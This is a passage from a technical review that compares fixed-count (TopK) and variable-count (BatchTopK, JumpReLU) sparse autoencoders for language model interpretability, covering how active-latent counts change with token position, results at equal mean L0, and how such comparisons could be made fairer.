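Both studies measured error, but neither plotted the number of active latents against position. A TopK dictionary uses the same number at every position. A JumpReLU dictionary can use more at later positions, so its error there is what remains after any extra latents have been added.

The idea of a shared price per latent helps to connect the two quantities. Suppose a token starts with error $A$, every $s$ further latents halve it, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. The best count is the one at which another latent would reduce the error by exactly $\lambda$, which gives

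$$e=\frac{\lambda s}{\ln 2}, \qquad k=s\,\log_2\frac{A}{e}.$$

The remaining error $e$ doesn't depend on the starting error at all. The table uses a price of 1.73 throughout.

| Starting error | Latents needed to halve it | Active latents | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 320 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 160 | 8 | 24 | 20 |
| 160 | 32 | 32 | 80 |
| 160 | 64 | 0 | 160 |

A larger starting error raises the number of latents used but leaves the remaining error at 10. The remaining error grows only when each latent removes a smaller share of it. The rising curve for the residual stream therefore suggests that later activations are more complicated, not just larger. In most of the table, more complicated activations also get more latents. The exception is the last row, where latents reduce the error too little to justify the penalty for using them, so the dictionary stops using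 them and the count is low even though the error is high.

This is a rough guide, because JumpReLU training balances reconstruction error against the sparsity penalty only on average over tokens. The Gemma Scope dictionaries are public, so anyone could check this conclusion by counting active latents at each position.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* offers a possible reason for a rise that levels off. It measured how long an activation stays tilted towards a latent's direction after the latent fires. In natural documents, the excess over the usual level fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$, where $\tau$ is the number of tokens since the latent fired. In a control text made of sentences from unrelated documents, it fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.9}$. At these rates, the excess falls to a quarter of its value at $\tau = 1$ by about $\tau = 76$ in natural documents and $\tau = 5$ in the control. Traces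 of earlier tokens would therefore build up over the first several dozen positions, until old ones faded about as fast as new ones arrived. A dictionary would use latents to represent these traces only if they exceeded its thresholds.

### Intrinsic dimension at each position

Lubana and colleagues tried to measure the growth in content without using a dictionary. They took activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B from many texts and estimated an intrinsic dimension separately for each position. Let $x_t^{(i)}$ be the activation at position $t$ of text $i$, scaled to length one. With $M$ texts, the estimate is

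$$\hat d(t)=\frac{M(M-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\big(x_t^{(i)}\cdot x_t^{(j)}\big)^2}.$$

The estimate is 1 divided by the average squared cosine similarity between the activations of two texts at the same position. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the average is $1/k$ and the estimate is $k$. If they nearly all point the same way, the estimate is close to 1. The more familiar estimators that were tried either required too much compute or saturated.

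The estimate rose steadily with position in both models. For comparison, the researchers built a stationary surrogate by randomly reordering the activations within each text, so that every position had the same mix of early and late activations. The surrogate's dimension stayed nearly constant. They concluded that activations become "denser" along a text and that the number of concepts needed to explain them changes with context.

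The rise is convincing, but it doesn't show that individual tokens contain more concepts. The estimate describes how much texts differ at a given position, whereas the per-token count describes a single activation. If there are 1,000 perpendicular features and every activation contains exactly one, chosen at random, the estimate is 1,000. If every activation contains 50 random ones, all with the same positive strength, the estimate falls to about 294, because two texts now often share features. The paper's derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the strengths of different features are nearly uncorrelated around zero, which can't hold when many features are present with positive values.

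Contexts also have to become more varied as texts go on. A model can have seen only a limited number of different contexts after two tokens, but almost every context is unique after 200. The dimension could grow for this reason alone, even if every activation contained the same number of features. A dictionary would then need more latents in total to cover the late positions, but not more active latents per token.

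### How much the context already contains

Lubana and colleagues also measured how much of an activation repeats what came before. They projected each activation onto the space spanned by the preceding tokens' activations and calculated the share of variance inside that space. With 500 preceding tokens, the share was as high as 80%.

This is an upper limit on what the context predicts, because the projection uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones. Some overlap would also occur by chance. A random 500-dimensional space inside Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would contain 22% of a random vector's squared length, so the overlap should be compared with the baseline the paper plots, not with zero.

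The same analysis showed that the correlations change along a text. The similarity between a token's activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier depended on the token's position in the text. In a stationary process, it would depend only on the distance between the tokens.

A dictionary's remaining error is much less predictable in this way. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tested a correction based on the latents active a fixed number of tokens earlier, with one fitted weight per latent. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Pythia-160M, the correction removed 0.89% of the error using the previous token and 0.22% using the token 32 places back. On Gemma-2-2B, it removed about 0.4% using the previous token. Latents from unrelated documents gave no improvement. The context therefore contains information that the dictionary misses, but this simple correction recovers very little of it.

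### Does a prior that ignores position keep the count constant?

The theoretical part of *Priors in Time* treats a dictionary's training loss as a statement about probabilities. The reconstruction error corresponds to how likely the activation is given the code, and the sparsity penalty corresponds to how likely the code was beforehand. For JumpReLU this prior is

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\big(-\lambda\|z_t\|_0\big),$$

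where $z_t$ is the code at position $t$. The penalty is a sum over tokens and has the same form for each, so the prior is a product of identical factors. Lubana and colleagues draw a corollary for the per-token counts $N_t$:

$$P(N_1,\dots,N_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(N_t),$$

with the same distribution at every position. They take this to mean that sparse autoencoders assume a roughly constant number of concepts over time, which conflicts with the growth in dimension.

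The corollary is correct about the prior, but the number of latents a dictionary uses also depends on the activation. Under the JumpReLU prior, each extra latent multiplies a code's probability by $e^{-\lambda}$, but the dictionary still adds the latent if it reduces the error by more than $\lambda$. In the table of starting errors, every row has the same penalty $\lambda$ and therefore the same prior, yet the counts range from 0 to 32. If late tokens resemble the third row and early tokens resemble the first, the dictionary uses 24 latents for late tokens and 16 for early ones without any information about position.

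Varying the penalty per active latent by position wouldn't help even with the usual objective, because the mean error at a given mean L0 is lowest when the penalty is the same for all tokens. Only TopK fully assumes a constant number of active latents, since its prior allows no count other than $k$. The paper's appendix likewise describes the JumpReLU and BatchTopK counts as draws from a distribution.

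The prior also assumes that positions are independent, which is a more serious limitation. If a text has been about cosmology for 200 tokens, the latents for cosmology are more likely to be useful on the next token. The standard rules can use this information only to the extent that the language model has already encoded it in the current activation.

### When the budget is too small for the local structure

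The paper's second theoretical result is the one from the section on theory: with a budget $K$ below the number $m$ of local directions, a dictionary with low error must use different latents for neighbouring activations. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching. (The main text also includes the case $K=m$, but the proof doesn't cover it.)

How much this matters depends on what counts as low error. If nearby activations fill a disc of radius $r$ evenly and the dictionary uses one fixed latent for all of them, the mean squared error is at least $r^2/4$. A dictionary whose error already exceeds this bound need not switch latents within the disc.

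The measured growth in dimension also doesn't show that late tokens need more latents than the dictionary allows them. The proposition concerns the number of directions in which activations vary near one point, but the estimate is made over all texts at a position. A long curve that winds through hundreds of dimensions has an estimated dimension in the hundreds, even though it varies in only one direction near each point. If the local dimension is higher at late tokens, a variable-count dictionary could activate more latents there, while a TopK dictionary could do so only by raising $k$ for every token.

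### Coding only what is new

If most of an activation repeats the context, a method could predict that part from earlier tokens and use sparse latents only for the rest. Temporal Feature Analysis, proposed by Lubana and colleagues, does this with an attention module that computes a predicted code for the current token from the preceding ones. The method then subtracts the predicted part of the activation and applies TopK or BatchTopK to the remainder, which gives a second, novel code. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the sum of the two codes.

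They trained it on one billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared normalised squared errors on three kinds of text. "Prediction only" has no novel code.

| Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Temporal Feature Analysis | Prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.34 |
| Web text | 0.19 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.36 |
| Computer code | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.38 |

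Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs about as well as standard dictionaries, and its predicted code accounts for 74–81% of the reconstruction's length. It differs mainly in what its codes represent. In stories, tokens from the same event had similar predicted codes, while the codes of standard dictionaries mostly grouped tokens by word. In conversations, the predicted codes separated the user's turns from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through the text. A measure of how much the path twists was about 2 for the predicted codes and 25–30 for standard dictionaries.

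Support switching would produce twisting paths like these, but they are weak evidence for it because the novel codes also twist by 25–30. A code that mainly describes the current word has to change whenever the word does, regardless of how many latents it uses.

The effect on the per-token count could be large. If the extra content at late positions is mostly accumulated context, the predicted code can absorb it, and the novel code wouldn't need more latents later in the text. It might even need fewer, because at the start there is nothing to predict from and the novel code has to represent the whole activation. After that, the count should depend on how surprising a token is rather than on its position. A training result with Llama-3.1-8B supports this. The novel code often took over and made the predicted code useless, and replacing TopK with BatchTopK for the novel code solved the problem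 completely. TopK's fixed count may work badly for the novel code because some tokens carry much more new information than others, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

The reported count leaves out the predicted code, which has no sparsity limit. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives the number of nonzero entries that the decoder actually reads, for this method and for the paper's own alternative. In that alternative, each latent $j$ has a state that fades at a learned rate:

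$$u_j(t)=u_j(t-1)+(1-\rho_j)\big(a_j(t)-u_j(t-1)\big).$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the latent's new activation at token $t$, $\rho_j$ is the share of the old state that the latent keeps, and the decoder takes the state $u$ as input.

| Model and method | New latents per token | Entries the decoder reads | Variance explained | Using only the 20 largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.931 | 0.929 |
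| Pythia-160M, Temporal Feature Analysis | 20.0 | 2,660 | 0.913 | 0.238 |
| Pythia-160M, persistent | 22.3 | 476 | 0.933 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 19.7 | 19.7 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Temporal Feature Analysis | 20.0 | 3,678 | 0.623 | 0.294 |
| Gemma-2-2B, persistent | 22.6 | 560 | 0.725 | 0.689 |

If only new latents were counted, all three methods would appear near a mean L0 of 20 on a sparsity–fidelity plot. But Temporal Feature Analysis depends on thousands of other entries and loses most of its accuracy without them. Most of the persistent dictionary's extra entries are small remainders that hardly matter. They also make its count grow with position by design, because the state starts each sequence empty and gains about 22 entries per token. It therefore needs at least 21 tokens to reach 476 entries, whatever the text contains.

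Temporal Feature Analysis also reconstructs worse than BatchTopK in this comparison, unlike in the original one. The training runs used half as many tokens, and its attention module adds about a billion parameters, so it may need more training.

Lubana and colleagues answer the objection about density by suggesting that the sparsity of the predicted code be measured by its rank, the number of independent directions that the codes of a text span. The predicted code has an effective rank of only about 20–30, compared with about 400 for the novel code. Rank is a reasonable measure of how much the predicted code varies within a text. It can't replace the per-token count, because a code that has 2,000 nonzero entries and never changes has rank 1, but someone reading it still has to deal with 2,000 entries.

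Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, take nearly the opposite approach. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level content and add a loss term that rewards these latents for having similar activations on adjacent tokens. The sparse code then continues to represent the context, but this takes up some of the active latents on every token. If the mean is 20 active latents and 8 represent the topic, 12 are left for everything else. Reconstruction appears to be only slightly worse. In the comparison from *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the method explained 92.4% of the variance on Pythia-160M and 70.2% on Gemma-2-2B, against 93.1% and 72.9% for BatchTopK, at almost the same mean L0.

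### Differences between kinds of text

Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on separate parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. Their dictionaries did best on DeepMind Mathematics, which consists of generated mathematics problems, and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They think that the mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because they trained the dictionaries mostly on English.

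If they are right about Europarl, its error may be high because the dictionary lacks latents for its features, even if its tokens contain no more features than other text. Activating more of the existing latents would then help little. A JumpReLU dictionary could activate few latents on text that it reconstructs badly, as in the last row of the table of starting errors. Error alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the text is more complex, and the researchers don't report counts of active latents for each part of the Pile.

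Delta loss also depends on how well the language model already predicts the text. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted dictionaries into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the loss on users' prompts sometimes went down. Their explanation is that chat training doesn't reward a model for predicting what users write, so it predicts prompts poorly and a change to its activations can improve those predictions by accident.

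*Priors in Time* reports smaller differences in error. The TopK dictionary explained 78% of the variance on web text, 75% on code and 71% on simple stories. The stories are hardly more complex than web pages, but the training data came from the Pile, so familiarity may again matter more than complexity.

In one *Gemma Scope* experiment, researchers applied dictionaries trained on the base model to answers written by the chat version. Rescaling the chat activations to the average norm of the base model's activations lowered mean L0 and made the trade-off between sparsity and error very slightly worse. The chat activations must have had larger norms on average, so more pre-activations had exceeded the thresholds. A dictionary can therefore activate more latents on one kind of text than on another partly because the activations have larger norms.

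### Contexts longer than in training

Researchers often train dictionaries on short contexts and then use them on long ones. If the number of active latents rises over roughly the first hundred tokens, the mean L0 of a variable-count dictionary depends on the length of the evaluation texts, even without any special tokens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the average number of active latents starts at 20, rises by 0.2 with each token until it reaches 40 at position 100, and then stays there. With the same dictionary and thresholds, the mean L0 is 26.5 over contexts of 64 tokens, the length that Gao and colleagues used, and 39.0 over 1,024 tokens. The error curves suggest that the effect could be real. In the residual stream, the error is still rising after 64 tokens, so a dictionary trained on contexts of that length gets no training on the positions where the error levels off.

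Training length seems to matter little for dictionaries whose latents carry state from one token to the next. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compares training sequences of 32 to 512 tokens on Pythia-160M. The median share of state that a latent keeps at each token rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 as the sequences got longer. With the longest sequences, the 95th percentile was still only 0.50, which means the state of such a latent halves with every token. Most of what these latents carry forward therefore comes from the last few tokens, which a sequence of 32 already includes.

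A fixed-count dictionary with $k=27$ would closely match the invented dictionary's mean L0 on 64-token texts. With the same settings on 1,024-token texts, its mean L0 would be 12 lower than the invented dictionary's. Raising $k$ to 39 would make the means match again, but the fixed-count dictionary would then use almost twice as many latents as the invented one on the first few tokens and slightly fewer on most of the rest.

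## Experiments that compare fixed and variable counts at equal mean L0

The first tests of TopK against variable-count rules on language models favoured variable counts, but several later ones ended in a near tie.

### The first comparisons

Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on one billion tokens of web text. On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with $k=32$, BatchTopK mostly had lower reconstruction error and delta loss than TopK across four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents. With 12,288 latents, BatchTopK beat TopK and JumpReLU on both measures at $k$ of 16, 32 and 64.

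On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, BatchTopK again beat TopK, and it had the lowest reconstruction error at all three mean L0 values (16, 32 and 64). Its delta loss was lower than JumpReLU's at 16 but higher at 32 and 64. JumpReLU may have lower delta loss at those values because BatchTopK keeps the largest values in the batch, while JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent and can also keep latents whose values are always small but which matter for predictions.

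The paper plots these results without giving exact values. Lubana and colleagues' measurements on Gemma-2-2B, given in the previous section, suggest how large the advantage might be. BatchTopK's error was 2–3.5% lower than TopK's, depending on the kind of text, presumably with the same $k$. If TopK followed the GPT-2 trend from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where doubling $k$ lowered the FVU by 19%, it would need about 10% more latents per token to lower its error by 3%.

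Ayonrinde found that Feature Choice and Mutual Choice both recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK at the same mean L0 on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Feature Choice limits how many tokens each latent can match. This fixes every firing frequency $p_i$, and therefore the mean L0, but lets the number of active latents per token vary. Ayonrinde gave common latents more matches than rare ones, following frequencies measured in public dictionaries. When every latent got the same number of matches instead, loss recovered was more than 10% worse at the same mean L0.

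But these tests changed more than the selection rule. Mutual Choice had the extra loss term for rarely active latents, and Feature Choice started from a trained Mutual Choice dictionary and had a second stage of training. The runs were also short, lasting 10,000 steps of 1,536 activations (about 15 million in total) unless a dictionary needed longer to converge.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on activations from a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens. The activations came from the residual stream and the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks at layers 9, 20 and 31. They compared JumpReLU with TopK and with Gated dictionaries, which also have a variable count and compute whether a latent is active separately from how large its value is. At a given mean L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated, and as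 well as TopK or slightly better.

### Later results are closer

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compares seven kinds of dictionary. Below a mean L0 of 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. TopK came second, ahead of JumpReLU and Gated, and ReLU came last. Letting the count vary is therefore not enough to beat TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the opposite order for TopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B.

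Three comparisons with published values show almost no difference:

| Model and dictionaries | Active latents per token | Unexplained, fixed count | Unexplained, variable count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TopK and BatchTopK | 32 | 31.93% | 31.97% |
| Qwen3-8B, cross-layer transcoders | 360 | 27.07% | 26.98% |
| GPT-2, TopK and JumpReLU | 64 and 65.2 | 14.1% | 14.0% |

The Llama result comes from *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, which trained dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on layer 15. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points is no evidence that either rule is better. The GPT-2 figures, given earlier, come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and leave out the dominant direction.

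The Qwen comparison, from Zhuo and colleagues, is the most informative because it relaxes one constraint at a time and keeps the training settings the same. The first version selects 10 latents per token at each of the model's 36 layers and leaves 27.64% unexplained. The second still selects 360 latents per token, but from any layer, and leaves 27.07%. The third selects from all layers and all tokens in the batch, so the count per token can also vary, and leaves 26.98%. Letting latents move between layers therefore reduced the unexplained share by 0.57 percentage points, and letting them also move between tokens reduced it by only another 0.09. The 0.09 difference is uncertain because Zhuo and colleagues measured the third version during training and the other two on held-out text.

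Dictionary size can also change which type has the lower error. Yin and colleagues list TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries with about 640 active latents on Pythia-160m. At the smallest of three sizes, 4,096 latents, JumpReLU had a squared error of 0.12 and TopK 0.15. At the largest size, JumpReLU had 0.26 and TopK 0.16. These dictionaries are hardly sparse. In the smallest TopK dictionary, fewer than 1,000 latents ever fired on the evaluation text, and 640 of them were active on each token. The delta losses are all between 0.007 and 0.010, smaller than the evaluation software's rounding steps of 1/64, or about 0.016.

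Scaling each activation to the same length might explain the tie on Llama, because it removes one reason to give some tokens more latents. But the published training set-up for BatchTopK also does this, and Bussmann and colleagues still found an advantage for BatchTopK. The results may differ between studies because of the layer, the amount of training or random variation between runs.

### What "equal mean L0" meant in each study

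TopK's mean L0 is known in advance, but BatchTopK's must be measured again once a threshold replaces batch selection. Bussmann and colleagues label their BatchTopK results with the $k$ used in training and don't report the count with the threshold. That count is probably close to $k$. A batch of 4,096 tokens with $k=32$ keeps 131,072 values, and the smallest of so many should hardly differ between batches, so its average should be a good threshold. Measurements from other studies support this. The BatchTopK dictionaries in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* came within 1.2 latents of their target of 64. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), which used activations from the image model DINOv3-B, the counts were 16.04 and 32.12 for targets of 16 and 32.

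Even such small deviations matter when two rules have nearly equal error. Based on the GPT-2 trend, using 63 latents instead of 64 would raise the error by about 0.5%, roughly four times the relative difference between TopK and BatchTopK on Llama.

In the BatchTopK version of Zhuo and colleagues, the count fell much further, from 360 to 289 latents, and the FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. If the GPT-2 trend applies to transcoders, the lost latents explain most of this rise, because the trend predicts an FVU of about 28.8% at 289 latents. Plotting this version at its nominal 360 would make it look worse than both fixed-count versions.

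Bussmann and colleagues left JumpReLU out of their comparison across dictionary sizes because they could not fix its L0. They also criticise Rajamanoharan and colleagues for directly comparing dictionaries with quite different sparsity. That objection applies to the interpretability ratings, which used the dictionaries closest to a mean L0 of 20, 75 and 150, but less to the fidelity results, which compare whole curves.

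Newer studies match JumpReLU's mean L0 more closely. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the mean L0 reaches its target. JumpReLU and BatchTopK then had roughly equal reconstruction and latent quality. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU dictionaries towards a target of 80 or 160 active latents, the same values it uses for $k$ in BatchTopK.

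Training to a target L0 can interfere with the comparison if it uses the squared penalty explained in the first section, because that penalty also penalises differences in L0 between tokens. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity with the squared and plain penalties. One might expect the squared penalty to do worse if variable counts were very valuable, but in their method the penalty can act only through the thresholds, each of which applies to all tokens alike, so it may not have made the counts much more equal. They don't report the spread under either penalty.

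#### The tokens included in the average

Using fewer latents on BOS tokens explains little of the advantage of variable counts. As calculated earlier, it could lower the FVU of a BatchTopK dictionary by only about 0.2% in 128-token sequences. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also excluded special tokens when they measured JumpReLU's small lead over TopK.

Other studies also exclude tokens with very large activations. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens whose activation norm was more than 20 times the batch average at any layer, and nearly all of these were first tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* removes BOS tokens and filters out activations whose norm is more than 10 times a reference value. This filtering makes the comparison fairer for ordinary text but removes the tokens on which fixed and variable counts probably differ most.

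Two dictionaries with equal mean L0 on one kind of text may have different means on another. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained TopK dictionaries with $k=50$ on Llama-3.1-8B activations from texts of up to 1,024 tokens, then replaced the fixed count with a threshold that activated 50 latents on average. On 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each, the mean L0 rose from 50 to 55, and the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. Late tokens in long documents therefore used more latents and were still harder to reconstruct. A dictionary that kept the TopK rule would have stayed at 50, so the two dictionaries would no longer have equal mean L0 on these documents.

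### The training rule and the inference rule

TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries differ in how they are trained and in how they select latents after training. Researchers can separate the two effects by running the same trained dictionary once with a fixed count and once with a threshold.

Gao and colleagues compared a fixed count with a threshold, which lets the count vary across tokens, at equal mean L0. In dictionaries trained with TopK, the threshold gave about the same error as the fixed count when mean L0 was below the $k$ used in training, and a higher error when it was above. In dictionaries trained with ReLU, the two methods gave nearly the same error at every mean L0 tested.

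Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They evaluated each dictionary with a fixed count of 64 active latents per token and with a threshold chosen to give a mean L0 of 64. The TopK dictionary explained 85.77% of the variance with the fixed count and 85.11% with the threshold. The BatchTopK dictionary explained only 0.13 percentage points more with the threshold than with the fixed count.

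Forcing the BatchTopK dictionary to use exactly 64 latents on every token increased its error very little. If it left about 14% of the variance unexplained, as TopK did, a variable count reduced the error by about 1%. On the GPT-2 trend, two extra latents per token would give the same reduction. Running the TopK dictionary with a threshold increased its error about as much as removing nine latents per token would. These conversions are rough, since the trend comes from another model, but both effects are small compared with the worked example in the theory section, where a shared budget halved the error. Either tokens differ much less in how many latents they need than in that example, or ranking latents by activation value achieves only part of the possible gain.

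When BatchTopK does better than TopK, most of the advantage may therefore come from training. Balagansky and colleagues point out that BatchTopK gives tokens different numbers of latents during training, which prepares the dictionary for more than one count. Their BatchTopK dictionaries kept improving when they raised the count at inference from 128 to 512, unlike the TopK dictionaries of Gao and colleagues described earlier. Ayonrinde also found that Mutual Choice dictionaries worked over a wider range of counts than TopK ones.

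TopK can get the same benefit with a fixed count at inference. Balagansky and colleagues' HierarchicalTopK method trains one dictionary on the average of its reconstruction errors at every count from 1 to 128 latents. At every sparsity level they tested, this dictionary matched or beat TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries trained for that level, although it used a fixed count on each token. This suggests that the training objective can matter at least as much as a variable count. It doesn't show that a fixed count is better, because the BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries did not have the same multi-level training.

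A result for one threshold rule can't be generalized to all dictionaries with variable counts. JumpReLU, ProLU (an earlier method), and Gated dictionaries whose two encoder parts share weights all give each latent its own threshold at inference, but they differ in how training sets the thresholds. On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that TopK had lower reconstruction error than ProLU and about the same as Gated. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK.

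*Llama Scope* gives another reason for converting its TopK dictionaries to a threshold, which is that it makes it easier to say when a latent fires. With TopK, a latent can be inactive on a token just because others are stronger there, whereas with a threshold, only its own pre-activation matters. Although these dictionaries are usually described as TopK, they have a variable count when used with the threshold. A comparison should therefore name the selection rule used in evaluation as well as the one used in training.

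### Do interpretability scores differ?

Bussmann and colleagues did not measure interpretability, but they expected BatchTopK's latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the methods are so similar. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the interpretability of latents from dictionaries with fixed and variable counts. They showed five human raters text on which a latent was active and asked whether the latent stood mostly for one thing. The raters gave JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents similar scores.

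The study could have missed a moderate difference because it collected only 405 ratings, 135 for each kind of dictionary. If about half of the latents get a "yes", two kinds would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The same researchers also ran an automated test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The average correlation between predicted and real activations rose slightly from Gated to JumpReLU to TopK, but scores varied far more within each kind. The averages also combine dictionaries with very different mean L0, and sparsity affects the score. In automated tests by Balagansky and colleagues, both TopK and BatchTopK latents were harder to explain with $k=128$ than with $k=32$.

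ReLU dictionaries provide a wider contrast with TopK. Gao et al. described each latent by short patterns of tokens and checked how well these predicted its activations. At similar mean L0, the share of activations the patterns found was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives. This probably has more to do with the many weak activations that ReLU lets through than with its variable count. He et al. had GPT-4o rate 768 latents from TopK-trained and ReLU dictionaries and found no significant difference, but they showed it only each latent's 20 strongest examples, which would hide any problem with weak activations.

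Other tests rank the rules differently. *SAEBench* includes Matryoshka dictionaries, a version of BatchTopK in which subsets of the latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. They did best on five of its eight measures, which include detecting known concepts, despite a worse trade-off between sparsity and fidelity than TopK or BatchTopK. JumpReLU's advantage at high mean L0 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B disappears at low mean L0, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it performed similarly to BatchTopK. Their measure of mixing between latents was lowest at a mean L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU. If the best value differs between rules, a comparison at 200 would test BatchTopK at its best and JumpReLU with too few active latents.

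*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measures the damage caused by removing individual latents. On layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of the same width, removing JumpReLU latents did more damage than removing TopK latents. The difference was small and ran opposite to the paper's comparison across different language models. The mean L0 values were only loosely matched, at 14, 26 and 95 for JumpReLU and 25, 50, 75 and 100 for TopK. Two JumpReLU dictionaries trained by different groups differed much more clearly, with median damage of 0.51 and 2.06 on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the training method apparently matters more here than whether the count is fixed.

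These tests all evaluate latents one at a time, so they don't measure how hard it is to understand the full list of latents active on a token. A variable count should make a difference to that difficulty.

### Is the mean the right cost?

The case for mean L0 starts with the total number of active latents. A thousand tokens with a mean of 32 have 32,000 active latents, however unevenly these are spread. That total determines how much storage the codes of a large corpus need, or how much compute it takes to run a program over every active latent. Someone doing either benefits from using fewer latents on BOS and more on a difficult word. A fixed count would also be a misleading description if tokens contain different numbers of concepts, because it would give some tokens too many latents and others too few. Bussmann and colleagues and Ayonrinde both defend variable counts on these grounds.

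A person who wants to understand what the model does on one token pays for that token's own list. A mean of 32 is little comfort if the interesting token has 80 active latents, and tokens worth studying may well be the complicated ones. The mean also understates what readers typically see when they start from a latent and look at texts on which it is active. Tokens with many active latents turn up more often in such searches. If readers pick an active latent at random from the whole corpus, the expected length of the list they find is

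$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]}=\mathbb{E}[N]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

In the worked example, where half of the tokens have 8 active latents and the other half have 24, this gives 20, although the mean is 16. With a fixed count of 16, both are 16.

The effort may also grow faster than the count if someone has to consider how the latents on a token interact. 8 latents form 28 pairs and 24 form 276, an average of 152 if the two counts are equally common. A fixed count of 16 has the same mean L0 but gives 120 pairs on every token, so the variable count gives 27% more pairs to check. In circuit tracing, which follows how latents influence one another across layers, a cap on the count would limit the size of the largest diagrams.

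A fixed count also let Zhuo and colleagues use a decoder that processes only the active latents, without having to handle lists of different lengths. In their set-up, this made each training step 2.9 times as fast. TopK also avoids the need to estimate a threshold after training, the step that went wrong in their BatchTopK version.

But a longer list isn't always harder to read, because some active latents hardly affect the model's output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues weighted each active latent by its estimated effect on the score of the correct next token and calculated the effective number of latents, which is low if a few dominate. As a share of all active latents, this number rose with mean L0 for all three kinds of dictionary, most strongly for TopK. A TopK list and a JumpReLU list of the same length may therefore differ in how hard they are to understand. The researchers warn against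 judging the latents' quality by this measure.

The last objection is that a variable count moves error from some tokens to others. As the worked example showed, the mean squared error can halve while easy tokens become much worse in relative terms. None of the comparisons between TopK and the variable-count rules breaks down the change in error by how many latents each token gained or lost, so it is unknown how much of the published gain comes from moving error between tokens. The near ties on Llama and Qwen don't settle this, because equal averages can hide gains on some tokens and losses on others.

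Mean L0 is still a sensible way to compare dictionaries by the total number of latents they activate across a set of tokens. It is a poor measure for anyone examining individual tokens, so a paper should also report the median and an upper percentile of the number of active latents per token. All of these come from the same evaluation run and take almost no extra work.

### Fairer comparisons

An alternative is to match an upper percentile of L0 instead of the mean. Suppose a BatchTopK dictionary uses a mean of 32 latents per token and at most 60 on 95% of tokens. A reader who cares about the longest lists of active latents might compare it with TopK at $k=60$. TopK would then use almost twice as many latents in total, and on the GPT-2 trend its error would be about 17% lower than at $k=32$. No advantage found so far for variable counts is nearly that large, so this comparison would favour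 TopK. It is useful mainly as a bound, because if BatchTopK came close even then, readers would have little reason to prefer TopK.

A better way to measure the benefit of long lists is to cap them. One could run a trained BatchTopK dictionary with its usual threshold, allow no token more than 60 active latents, and lower the threshold slightly to restore the mean of 32. Repeating this with caps of 50, 40 and 32 would show how much the longest lists reduce error. At a cap of 32, every token would have exactly 32 active latents. Balagansky and colleagues tested the equivalent fixed count at a mean of 64 and found the result only 0.13 percentage points worse, so moderate caps may do almost no harm.

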